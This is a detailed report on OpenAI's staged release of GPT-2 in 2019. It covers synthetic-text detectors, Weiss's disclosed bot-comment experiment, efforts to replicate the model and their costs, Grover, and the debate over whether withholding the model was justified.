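Releasing the full model would be less risky if platforms could reliably recognise synthetic text. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. It was about 95% accurate at distinguishing the full GPT-2's writing from web pages written by people. The test used equal numbers of each, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

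The detector's accuracy depended heavily on how GPT-2 had chosen its words. One common method, called top-k sampling, lets a model choose only from a fixed number of the likeliest next words, such as 40. This leaves out rarer words that people sometimes use, which makes the text easier for software to detect. When OpenAI trained a detector only on top-k text, it was about 99% accurate on similar text but only about 50% accurate on text that GPT-2 had generated without the restriction. OpenAI reached 95% by training the detector on more varied text, generated with a different method. The detector also needed about 70 words to reach 90% accuracy, so it would be less reliable on many social media posts.

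In August OpenAI estimated that a detector used in practice would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. If synthetic posts are rare, a less accurate detector could flag mostly human ones. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a language model, and its detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch 95 of the synthetic posts but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about one in six of the 590 flagged posts would be synthetic.

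| Accuracy on both kinds of post | Synthetic posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flagged posts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99.9% | About 100 | About 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | About 100 | About 1 | 99% |

A website that deleted every flagged post at 95% accuracy would therefore remove about five human-written posts for each synthetic one. This example assumes equal error rates for human and synthetic text, but OpenAI did not report the two rates separately, an omission that Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) later complained about in *Tortured phrases*. A detector that missed more synthetic posts but rarely flagged human ones would be more useful to most websites, which is why the Middlebury team still saw some value in Grover.

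OpenAI concluded in November that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address. Platforms already used metadata against human spammers, and it remains useful even if a model's writing becomes impossible to tell from a person's. OpenAI published the detector to help other researchers, but admitted that attackers could use it to find text that would escape detection.

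### What is known about later misuse?

A test by Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, showed how GPT-2 could disrupt a government consultation. He ran it from 26 to 30 October 2019, just before the full release, and used only the smallest model, although later accounts of misuse sometimes include it. His paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, explains that US agencies must consider relevant public comments before adopting many kinds of rules. Idaho was seeking federal permission to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and the government had invited comments online.

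Weiss fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments about similar proposals in other states. He read about 2,000 of the comments it generated, kept the best 1,001 and had a program submit them over four days. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the government received. The website began to block his computer after 897 submissions, so he sent the rest through different internet addresses. He then told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them, so they did not affect the decision. The Harvard Gazette (2020) reported that, while studying how advocacy groups influence legislation, he had realised how easily bots could flood such websites.

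He also asked 108 people, who had all passed a test with more obvious examples, to tell a sample of his machine-written comments from other people's. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as guessing. They recognised only 31% of the machine-written comments, because they tended to assume that a person had written what they read.

The task suited GPT-2 because the comments were short and Weiss had discarded about half of those he read. Some of the human comments looked more mechanical than the machine's, and a few still contained the words "[Insert Comment Here]". Even so, the test shows a weakness in releasing models by size. OpenAI had published the smallest GPT-2 immediately because it seemed much less dangerous than the others, but it was good enough for this task when combined with fine-tuning, some human selection and a poorly protected website.

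Weiss's comments also show how little OpenAI's monitoring could cover. They were on a public government website when OpenAI was preparing to announce that it had seen no misuse. That statement may have been accurate, since Weiss was running a test and OpenAI was mainly watching forums where people might discuss an attack. A real propagandist could have done the same without discussing it there or telling the agency afterwards.

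In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and colleagues used OpenAI's detector to search 500 million English web pages for synthetic text. They found a sudden rise in the share of low-quality pages at the beginning of 2019 and suggested better text generators as one possible cause. This is weak evidence of GPT-2 misuse, because the detector also gave high scores to machine translations, pages stuffed with search keywords and other bad writing. OpenAI also didn't release even the smallest model until mid-February 2019, and it released the larger ones later.

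Cabanac and his colleagues had a similar problem with scientific papers. They noticed strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", and found many of them in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. OpenAI's detector flagged an unusually large number of the journal's recent abstracts as synthetic. But the researchers had no definitive proof that a language model had written the abstracts, and thought some authors had used free websites that reword existing text. Neither study identified anyone who had deliberately used GPT-2 to deceive people.

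### What did OpenAI recommend to other developers?

OpenAI ended its November report with three recommendations. One was that researchers develop clear methods for weighing the risks and benefits of a release, with help from people outside AI, because OpenAI had found this difficult. It had begun work on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and non-profit organisations.

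It also recommended a better system for sharing unreleased models with outside researchers. Each GPT-2 partnership had required detailed negotiations, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested that a single check might instead give a researcher access to several models. They warned that every additional partner would increase the risk of a leak. But if developers shared models with only a few partners, researchers without the money to train their own could fall behind.

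The third recommendation was that AI laboratories, which usually keep unpublished work private, talk to one another before they publish. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it often did not know whom to contact or how much either side could say. It was largely unable to find out how far other attempts had progressed.

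## How hard was GPT-2 to copy, and how much time did the delay buy?

Copying GPT-2 took skills that many computer science students had and about $50,000 worth of computing. Two students at Brown University published a comparable model 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI released the original 75 days after that. The delay kept a model of this quality from the general public for about six months, but a group with money could have trained its own much sooner.

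### Howard's estimate

To reproduce GPT-2, another group needed code, training text and computing power. OpenAI had described the model's design and explained how it collected the text, so computing power looked like the main obstacle. OpenAI did not say in its announcement or paper what its training run had cost. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated the computing power needed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement. He started from the first GPT, which took eight GPUs a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. OpenAI had probably made its training more efficient since then, but GPT-2 had probably also gone through its training text more times, and Howard assumed these two effects cancelled out. That left ten times the work, or 80 GPUs for a month.

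Amazon was renting out spare servers with eight GPUs each for $7.34 an hour, so the sum was:

- one server for a month: $7.34 × 24 hours × 30 days, or about $5,300
- ten servers for a month: about $53,000, which Howard rounded to $50,000
- the same with trial and error: perhaps twice as much, or $100,000

A group willing to wait could spend less. Howard put the cost of eight GPUs and a machine to hold them at about $20,000, and they would finish the job in ten months. Most organisations working on AI already had that many GPUs, and Amazon and Google gave start-ups and researchers large amounts of free computing. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

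Howard's estimate was rough because the cost of training depends on both a model's size and how much text it processes, and he had to guess the amount of text. It was still close to a later estimate by Karpathy (2026), who calculated in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPUs (chips designed for AI) running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Andrej Karpathy is a co-founder of OpenAI, but he took these figures from a 2019 Reddit thread and a published description of the model, not from the company's accounts.

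### Connor Leahy's model

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. He had never used a TPU or worked with this type of model. Leahy (2019) estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the project took him 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". He wrote the rest himself, including the code that loaded the text and trained the model.

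Leahy got his computing from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends TPUs to researchers for free. His first TPUs had too little memory for the full model, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff emailed to ask for his feedback. He mentioned that he was trying to make GPT-2 and would need a whole "pod", a large group of linked TPUs, and they offered him one. He trained the model on a pod for about a week, and later valued the computing he had used at about $43,000.

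Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had assumed OpenAI was keeping GPT-2 to itself out of corporate greed, and he told Shevlane that the secrecy had made copying it more attractive. He emailed OpenAI when he announced his plan, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described the risks in more detail than OpenAI had in public, using examples such as Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risks more seriously after the call but still meant to publish.

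Buck Shlegeris changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, thought releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm. He worried that developers of far more powerful systems might one day need to delay a release without losing out to less careful rivals. GPT-2 was an early chance to make such delays normal, and Leahy did not want to be the first person known for undermining the attempt. On 13 June he announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep the model private. He still stood by most of his earlier writing, but now thought researchers should not have to fear "repercussions or ridicule for delaying release".

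By then he also knew that his model was much worse than GPT-2. In *Addendum*, a note he posted the same day, Leahy gave its perplexity on three standard tests, which he had calculated with help from OpenAI:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mainly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

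To calculate perplexity, take the average over the whole test of the penalty that a training program uses, and raise *e* (about 2.718) to that power:

perplexity = *e*^(average penalty)

On LAMBADA, GPT-2's score is equivalent to giving the correct word a probability of about 12% each time, while Leahy's is equivalent to less than 1%. His model did slightly worse than the best one before GPT-2, which had a perplexity of 99, equivalent to a probability of about 1%.

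Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so the problem was in how he trained the model. He did not know all of OpenAI's training settings, he had collected his own text, and he used a different training algorithm because the usual one needed more memory than his TPUs had. He missed the model's poor quality because he had made what he called "rookie mistakes" in testing, such as letting the test text mix with the training text. He thought the finished model wrote worse than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, but that its faults were easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on the Grover fake-news generator, agreed. He told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and could have done much better with another month and more training text.

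This makes Leahy's decision not to publish his model weak evidence that the research community could hold back a dangerous one. Publishing it would have done little harm, although he worried that someone might save computing by training a better model from it. His experience does show that in the spring of 2019 a newcomer with a GPT-2-sized budget could follow the published description and still fail to match GPT-2.

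### OpenGPT-2, the first public copy

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two Brown students, succeeded two months later. On 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, they released a 1.5-billion-parameter model for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, says that neither had previous experience with language models. They adapted the training code that Grover's developers had published in May and kept most of its settings, which spared them much of Leahy's guesswork.

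They also had to rebuild the training text. They gathered web pages from Reddit links with more than three upvotes, then removed non-English text, near-duplicates and very short documents. They left out Wikipedia because many standard tests contain passages from it, and a model trained on those passages would get misleading scores. They published the result as OpenWebText, so other researchers had substitutes for both the model and the dataset that OpenAI had withheld. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month almost four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

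Gokaslan and Cohen reported that their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Shevlane compared the figures and found that their model was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. It was the first model of roughly that quality that the public could easily download.

They valued the computing for one training run at about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate. But Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had trained ten versions with about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, and that the first version turned out to be the best. Howard's allowance for trial and error was therefore much too small for this project, though Gokaslan considered most of the extra computing a waste. He thought someone who trained a single model on slower equipment, and could wait more than a month, might do it for under $10,000.

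Google had a commercial reason to help. According to Gokaslan, it was much easier at first to train a model like GPT-2 on TPUs than on other companies' chips, and Google wanted researchers to publish work that demonstrated this. Staff of its research programme asked the students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's had attracted too much attention. The students said in their post that Google's support did not mean it endorsed their views.

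Gokaslan and colleagues published the model partly to show that GPT-2 was not as difficult to replicate as OpenAI's strategy required. They argued that if two master's students could do it, a great many others could too. They also believed that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They had written to GPT-2's developers with technical questions but received no reply, and, unlike Leahy, they did not discuss the release with OpenAI's policy staff.

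### Who else had a similar model?

On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2, although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated its work. Several other developers had models of similar size or larger by September, and they made different choices about releasing them:

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
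| Facebook and Harvard University | A model for research on detecting synthetic text, June 2019 | 1.4 billion | Weights withheld |
| NVIDIA, the chipmaker | Megatron, August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Training code published, weights withheld |
| Salesforce | CTRL, September 2019 | 1.6 billion | Weights published |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover-Mega, the largest Grover | About the same as the full GPT-2 | Weights withheld in May, published in September |

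NVIDIA's model had more than five times as many parameters as GPT-2. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA withheld the weights to avoid bad publicity, since OpenAI had made people nervous about text generators. But NVIDIA published the training code, and had good reason to, because the code made its GPUs easier to use for this kind of work. Gokaslan thought that a high school student with enough money could use the code to train a large model.

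Some smaller companies held back out of courtesy. Hugging Face trained its own version of GPT-2 and promised not to release a larger model than OpenAI had. One of its employees told Shevlane that doing so would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from OpenAI's work. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's policy out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it.

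Salesforce released its language model, CTRL, without a delay. CTRL gave users more control than GPT-2 did. For example, they could request text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. This control answered a common objection that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful to propagandists. Salesforce's researchers discussed the release beforehand with the Partnership on AI, but not with OpenAI's policy team. They asked users not to promote violence or hatred with CTRL, and acknowledged that the request was not legally binding.

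### How long did the delay last?

| Date in 2019 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | 0 |
| 20 August | OpenAI releases the 774-million-parameter model | 187 |
| 22 August | Gokaslan and Cohen publish OpenGPT-2 | 189 |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 | 264 |

For the last 75 days of the staged release, OpenAI withheld a model only slightly better than one anyone could download. Shevlane estimates that a malicious person could have downloaded something similar to the full GPT-2 after about four to seven months. Four months is roughly when Grover's developers began sending their largest model to researchers who emailed them, with few checks on who was asking, and seven months is when CTRL was released.

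These figures apply to people who could only download a finished model. A well-funded group could have begun training its own in February. Howard's figures suggest it would have needed about a month of computing and up to $100,000, plus time to prepare the text and correct mistakes like Leahy's. It might well have had a working copy by early summer, and it would have had no reason to tell anyone. The delay therefore probably hindered state-backed propagandists the least.

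Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November that the nine-month delay was meant to give OpenAI time to study the risks of each model size, other researchers time to work on defences, and the public time to become a little more sceptical of what it read. The first two happened, at least in part. By November OpenAI had the Cornell and Middlebury studies and a working detector, although it had given its partners private access to the larger models and could have commissioned the same studies before announcing GPT-2. There is less evidence that the public became more sceptical. Participants in the Cornell survey often explained away inaccuracies in the synthetic stories, which suggested to Solaiman and colleagues that the participants were highly credulous.

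In the same report, OpenAI admitted that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, since it had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller models, and "motivated actors can still replicate results even if we choose not to release". This rules out withholding such a model indefinitely, but OpenAI's aim in February was only to have fewer early copies and more time for discussion. By that standard, the delay worked for about six months, largely because other companies chose to cooperate. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to its decision to release the full GPT-2 in November.

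### What does it cost to reproduce GPT-2 now?

High computing costs protected GPT-2 from being copied for a while, but they have since fallen about a thousandfold. Karpathy maintains nanochat, a small, freely available program for training language models, and keeps a record of how quickly it can train one that matches GPT-2. The runs use a server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which rents for about $24 an hour. The October 2025 figure comes from Willison's *nanochat* (2025), and the later times come from nanochat's *Leaderboard*.

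| Date | Training time | Cost at $24 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 12 hours | $288 |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 3 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 9 March 2026 | 1.80 hours | $43 |

Karpathy attributes the fall to better chips, software, training methods and data. The improvement on 3 March came from switching to different training text. AI agents working without human help found all the changes behind the record six days later. Apidog, a software company, reports a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40. According to nanochat, a two-hour run costs about $15 on spare servers that the owner can take back at any time.

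"Matching GPT-2" here means beating its average score on 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. The new models differ from GPT-2 in design. The margin is small. When Karpathy repeated the 3 March run seven times, three of the models fell short of GPT-2's score, though the average of all seven was just above it. The tests do not measure how convincing a model's news stories are, which was OpenAI's main concern in 2019. The prices cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it, just as the Brown students' $50,000 left out their nine other models.

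## What did critics and defenders of the GPT-2 decision argue?

Critics said that OpenAI was seeking publicity for an ordinary advance, that openness would protect the public better than secrecy, and that withholding the model would hurt students and researchers but not hostile governments. Defenders replied that GPT-2 could let people fake public opinion for very little money. Some also thought it wise to practise restraint with a model that was not very dangerous. Events later in 2019 supported the critics' case for giving researchers more access, but gave little support to the idea that people who know about text generators can recognise their output.

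### Was it publicity for an ordinary advance?

Many people suspected that OpenAI had held GPT-2 back to get attention. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) summarised their theory that news outlets would cover the research more if they could present it as a story about dangerous AI, and that this coverage would make OpenAI better known and its safety work look more valuable. François Chollet, the creator of the software library Keras, was among those who called the partial release a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*.

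Zachary Lipton wrote in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, the blog post that Zeus News reproduced, that GPT-2 was good work but a "science-as-usual step forward" that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two. He could not see what OpenAI would achieve by withholding it. Lipton took the general risk seriously, having trained a model to write fake product reviews in 2015. He objected to OpenAI attaching a shallow discussion of that risk to a press campaign, and said the company had a record of winning coverage for immature research. He still thought both sides might be partly right, since OpenAI's staff could have both wanted attention and been alarmed by the fake articles.

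Lipton reported that Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at NVIDIA, accused OpenAI of using "too dangerous to release" as clickbait, although OpenAI had not used that phrase. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, Matt Gardner, another researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement while no researcher he knew of had.

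In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Stanford student Eric Zelikman responded to the claim that GPT-2 was ordinary. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 18.3 to 17.48, or about 4%. One researcher joked on Twitter that this small improvement had apparently made language models dangerous. But on LAMBADA, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 99 to 8.6. Zelikman gave the LAMBADA result more weight because that test measures whether a model can keep track of a whole passage, which it must also do to write a coherent article.

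The LAMBADA result may overstate GPT-2's lead, because Zelikman had no LAMBADA score for Transformer-XL, the Google model that had held the WikiText record. On WikiText, however, Transformer-XL had an advantage because it was trained on that collection and GPT-2 was not specifically prepared for it.

Zelikman agreed with Lipton that the design was not new and that most of the improvement came from more data and computing. He thought this made the result worth knowing, because performance was still rising with size and a larger model would probably do even better. Howard said that academics judged GPT-2 by its technical novelty, but every non-specialist he had spoken to was amazed by what it could do. A model without a new design can still be the first to make a particular kind of misuse practical.

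Lipton questioned what withholding the model would achieve. The first freely downloadable model of similar quality took about six months to appear, longer than he expected, but he was right that OpenAI had no lasting technical lead to protect.

The charge about OpenAI's motives is difficult to settle. Shevlane points out that when a laboratory warns of a dangerous new ability, it also claims credit for creating it. University researchers already resented company laboratories for marketing their papers so well, and many read OpenAI's warning as a boast. OpenAI could have been both seeking publicity and sincerely worried. The embargoed press briefing supports the researchers' suspicion, while employees' memories of alarming one another with fake news in private support OpenAI's account.

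### Would openness have protected the public?

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online AI magazine The Gradient, wanted OpenAI to release the full model. In the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict access to them. A deceptive technology, he argued, loses most of its power once people know what it can do.

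Zhang's main example was Photoshop. Stalin's regime could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave high school students the same ability, but society was largely unharmed because everyone had heard of it. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of generated text in the same way, so he wanted as many people as possible to know what GPT-2 could do.

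Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to help a malicious person. In OpenAI's story about unicorns, the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and he suspected that an absurd opening made an absurd continuation look better than it was. But after Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that he had looked at the wrong set of unselected samples, Zhang added a correction and said that the right ones were much closer in quality to the published stories.

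Zelikman thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people on social media mostly use pictures to reinforce what they tell one another in words. If they stop trusting pictures, they still have the words, but if they stop trusting the words too, they have much less to fall back on.

He worried most about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. Someone had already done this during a US government consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Those fake comments were easy to spot because they used almost the same format. Paying people to write varied comments avoids this problem but is slow and expensive. With GPT-2, one person could produce any number of short, varied comments on either side of any argument.

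Zelikman then considered how people might adapt, and found a drawback in each method:

- Websites could check that every user is a real person, but users would lose some anonymity and could sell their verified accounts.
- People could listen only to those they already trust, but this would create echo chambers and make open forums almost useless.
- People could write longer and more complex posts, which GPT-2 handled badly, but few want to write an essay every time they comment, and a better model might soon catch up.

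Later evidence mostly supports Zelikman on this point. Participants in Weiss's experiment with public comments knew that a machine had written some of the comments, but they did no better than guessing at identifying which ones. Awareness helped with Photoshop partly because an edited picture often shows something surprising enough to make people check, whereas a comment opposing a change to Medicaid is not surprising. Someone who knows about text generators can trust all such comments less, but this also harms the people who wrote real ones.

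Zhang's argument still partly holds for institutions. A government agency that knows about the problem can change how it collects comments, and Weiss could demonstrate the problem only because OpenAI had released a model. However, he used the smallest model, so his work does not show that the public needed the full GPT-2.

People could also learn about the danger without the weights, since OpenAI's announcement had already put text generators in the headlines. Zhang replied that few people outside the field read OpenAI's blog. Projects built on open models, such as a popular website that showed computer-generated faces, reached many more. Howard agreed that a tool remains "abstract and mysterious" to people who cannot try it.

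### Did withholding the model harm research?

Zhang also argued that withholding the model was bad for science. Researchers progress quickly when they can build on one another's code, and they need the model to check a surprising result. He thought people would believe OpenAI because of its reputation, but that less honest laboratories might use the same secrecy to hide false claims. He feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and that 2019 would be the "inflection point" at which the field turned from open to closed.

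Zhang would accept a short delay in releasing an especially dangerous deceptive technology, to let the public absorb the news, if the developer committed to a release date. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full but never committed to a date in advance.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no firm position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but strongly criticised how it had done so. OpenAI had published a short list of possible misuses without rigorously assessing any of them, and other researchers could not assess them for themselves without the model. The EFF also worried about the example this set for private laboratories, which already had commercial reasons to keep data and code secret. The custom of open publication was one of the few pressures on them to share.

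EFF rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means a delay that ends in publication. In February, OpenAI had no plan or date for publishing the full model, and no software maker could fix the problem in the meantime. EFF thought waiting would make matters worse, because powerful institutions would copy the model while everyone else remained ignorant of the risks. It asked OpenAI to give academics full access and to consult a wider group before making such a decision again.

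OpenAI later met some of these demands through its staged release and its four research partnerships. But most researchers had to wait for the public releases like everyone else. According to Shevlane, many found this insulting and saw GPT-2's safety as a scientific question for their own field to answer.

An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin disagreed. Robin thought that AI researchers could help detect machine-written text, but that they knew little about how someone might use it to bring down a government in East Africa, for example. OpenAI was consulting disinformation specialists about such uses.

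One doctoral student who favoured letting the whole field explore a model together admitted to Shevlane that by the time researchers discover a public model is dangerous, it is too late to withdraw it. Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn what a technology does to society only after it has spread too far to reverse. OpenAI tried to avoid this by learning from the small models while the large ones were still private.

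However, OpenAI weakened its own plan by giving so few researchers access. The Brown students who published OpenGPT-2 had wanted to study GPT-2 itself, and trained their own version after failing to get it. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that before he built Grover, OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld models, without the weights or any way to change how it selected words. If OpenAI had given researchers more access, they might have had less reason to make copies, and the delay might have lasted longer.

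### Do defenders need the model?

Zellers thought withholding GPT-2 was itself dangerous, because researchers would have no defence ready when a determined propagandist built something better. His team responded with Grover, a model that could both write fake news and detect it. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) described training it on 120 gigabytes of news articles, each labelled with its website, date, authors and headline. A user could supply some of these details, such as the name of a newspaper and a headline linking vaccines to autism, and Grover would write a matching article. It could then invent an author and improve the headline. This gave users much more control over the text than GPT-2 did.

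The researchers paid people to rate how trustworthy articles seemed, on a scale from 1 to 3. They tested 100 articles of each kind, with three raters per article. Articles from real propaganda websites scored 2.19 on average, while Grover's versions of them scored 2.42. Grover's imitations of ordinary news articles scored lower than the originals.

Zellers and colleagues built a detector by adapting Grover to classify articles instead of writing them, and trained it on 5,000 Grover-generated articles and many real ones. It was 92% accurate on equal numbers of real and generated articles, compared with 73% for the best detector based on another model. The team concluded that Grover was the best defence against its own output, and that researchers should therefore release strong text generators.

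The result depended on the size of both models. Packt Hub's *GROVER* gives these figures from the research:

| Size of the detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smaller than the generator | Below 81% |
| Same size as the generator | About 90% |
| Larger than the generator | Above 98% |

This supports releasing the largest models to people who build detectors. It also suggests that whoever can afford the larger model will have the advantage. *Fake News Detector*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described this as the start of an arms race. Zellers had estimated in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019) that the largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train, and that a serious propagandist could probably afford a much larger model.

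OpenAI's later work casts doubt on the claim that a good detector has to be a text generator. OpenAI built its 95%-accurate detector from RoBERTa, which, like BERT, is not designed to write articles. That score is not directly comparable with Grover's 92%, because the two teams tested different kinds of text. But the result shows that detector developers most need a large supply of machine-written examples, and OpenAI had published hundreds of thousands in May.

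Having the weights is still an advantage. OpenAI's detector failed on text that GPT-2 had generated in an unfamiliar way, and a researcher with only a fixed collection of samples cannot generate new kinds to train on. The researcher also cannot fine-tune the model to see how an attacker might disguise its writing. Zellers thought a restricted demonstration was useless for his work for this reason.

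Zellers gave two other reasons for releasing Grover. Other people could easily replicate it, and he thought it was not yet good enough to do much harm. People would have to guide it closely to keep propaganda on message, and Grover's detector could catch most of what it wrote. But his team had also found that readers trusted Grover's propaganda more than the original, and a detector protects readers only if the websites they visit use it. Zellers acknowledged to Shevlane that detectors would work only if platforms cooperated and the public wanted to know what was fake.

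Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing a fake-news generator along with its detector would make the world safer, when giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would not. Zellers answered that he would give the guns only to researchers, who could study them to design better protection. Shevlane replies in his thesis that studying a weapon does not always reveal a defence. Another researcher told him that even if everyone had had early nuclear technology, the world would still not have good defences against nuclear bombs.

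Shevlane had also examined this question with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). As he summarises their view in the thesis, it is far from clear that publishing AI research always helps people prevent misuse more than it helps others commit it. The answer depends partly on how defenders can use what they learn. In computer security, many experts argued that publishing a flaw pushes the software's maker to fix it quickly. With synthetic text, every website would have to decide whether to run and pay for a detector, and a future model's text might be too humanlike for any detector to work.

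Shevlane compares this with a 2011 dispute over whether to publish two papers on how to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Supporters said publication would help scientists recognise dangerous mutations in the wild, while opponents feared bioterrorism. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing the papers, and the government backed the recommendation. No public body had a similar role in AI, so OpenAI and the Grover team each made their own rules.

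The Grover team chose a compromise in the spring of 2019. They published the training code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size, but gave the largest generator only to researchers who applied. More than 30 teams received it. Shevlane got the impression that Zellers would have been happy to publish it straight away. Zellers told him he had waited because an immediate release might "rub people the wrong way", and because some researchers he had spoken to considered such models dangerous. The restriction may also have been easy to get around, because the largest detector was a modified version of the generator that an attacker might have been able to convert back. The team made the largest generator public on 17 September 2019, explaining on the project's code page, *Grover* (2019), that other large models were available.

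Zellers was dissatisfied with this system because checking applicants took time and his team had invented the rules alone. He suggested that researchers could first publish the code for a smaller model, then let reviewers vote on whether to release the full weights.

### Did withholding stop only people without money?

Anandkumar told a panel discussion that withholding the model would do little to stop malicious people from reproducing it, because "there's already so much available in the open", according to VentureBeat. She argued that it would instead hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the least computing power of their own.

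Howard estimated that anyone could copy GPT-2 for up to $100,000. He most feared foreign governments trying to influence an election, for whom this was a small expense. The only practical defence he saw was to use the same tools to identify and counter disinformation. He thought this would work best if a large community took part, as with Wikipedia, but most of that community could not afford to train a model.

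Howard also saw an advantage in the delay. In computer security, a "zero-day" attack exploits a flaw before defenders have had time to prepare. Releasing GPT-2 without warning would have been similar, and he was not sure he wanted to encourage that habit in AI. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model, since releasing it would bring misuse sooner and withholding it would mean fewer defences and less public understanding.

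Zelikman accepted that governments and large companies could train their own versions. He concluded that lawmakers should regulate how companies use and distribute text generators, and that OpenAI's decision gave lawmakers some time to do so. He also suggested giving non-profit institutions the model under contract for specific research, to help the academics Anandkumar was worried about.

The objection is strongest when applied to state propagandists, but it overlooks spammers, online trolls and small political groups, who might use a free model but not spend tens of thousands of dollars to make one. Solaiman and colleagues thought easy access mattered for this group. They compared text generators with the app that let unskilled people make deepfakes, and expected misuse to grow if someone built an equally simple tool for producing text in bulk.

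Lack of money did not stop everyone either. Leahy and the Brown students trained their models on computing that Google gave them for free. Withholding GPT-2 mainly excluded people who lacked the skill to train a model or had neither money nor a sponsor. Some of them would have been spammers, but others were the students and small organisations that Anandkumar and Howard had in mind.

### The case for practising restraint early

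At the February panel discussion, which TWIML streamed live as *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019), OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage cautiously defended the decision. According to VentureBeat, they said OpenAI was not confident enough that people would use GPT-2 more for good than for harm. This argument was about GPT-2 itself, and it grew weaker as OpenAI found little misuse.

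Zelikman mainly argued that researchers should develop rules on models like GPT-2, which he called a "good toy example" with real but limited consequences, before they had to make harder decisions. This argument did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. OpenAI's "Cameron" reasoned the same way, and Buck Shlegeris used the same argument to persuade Leahy not to publish his copy. If the decision was wrong, people who wanted to use a text generator were delayed by a few months. If researchers waited for a clearly dangerous model, they would have to invent their rules in a hurry, perhaps after someone had already released it.

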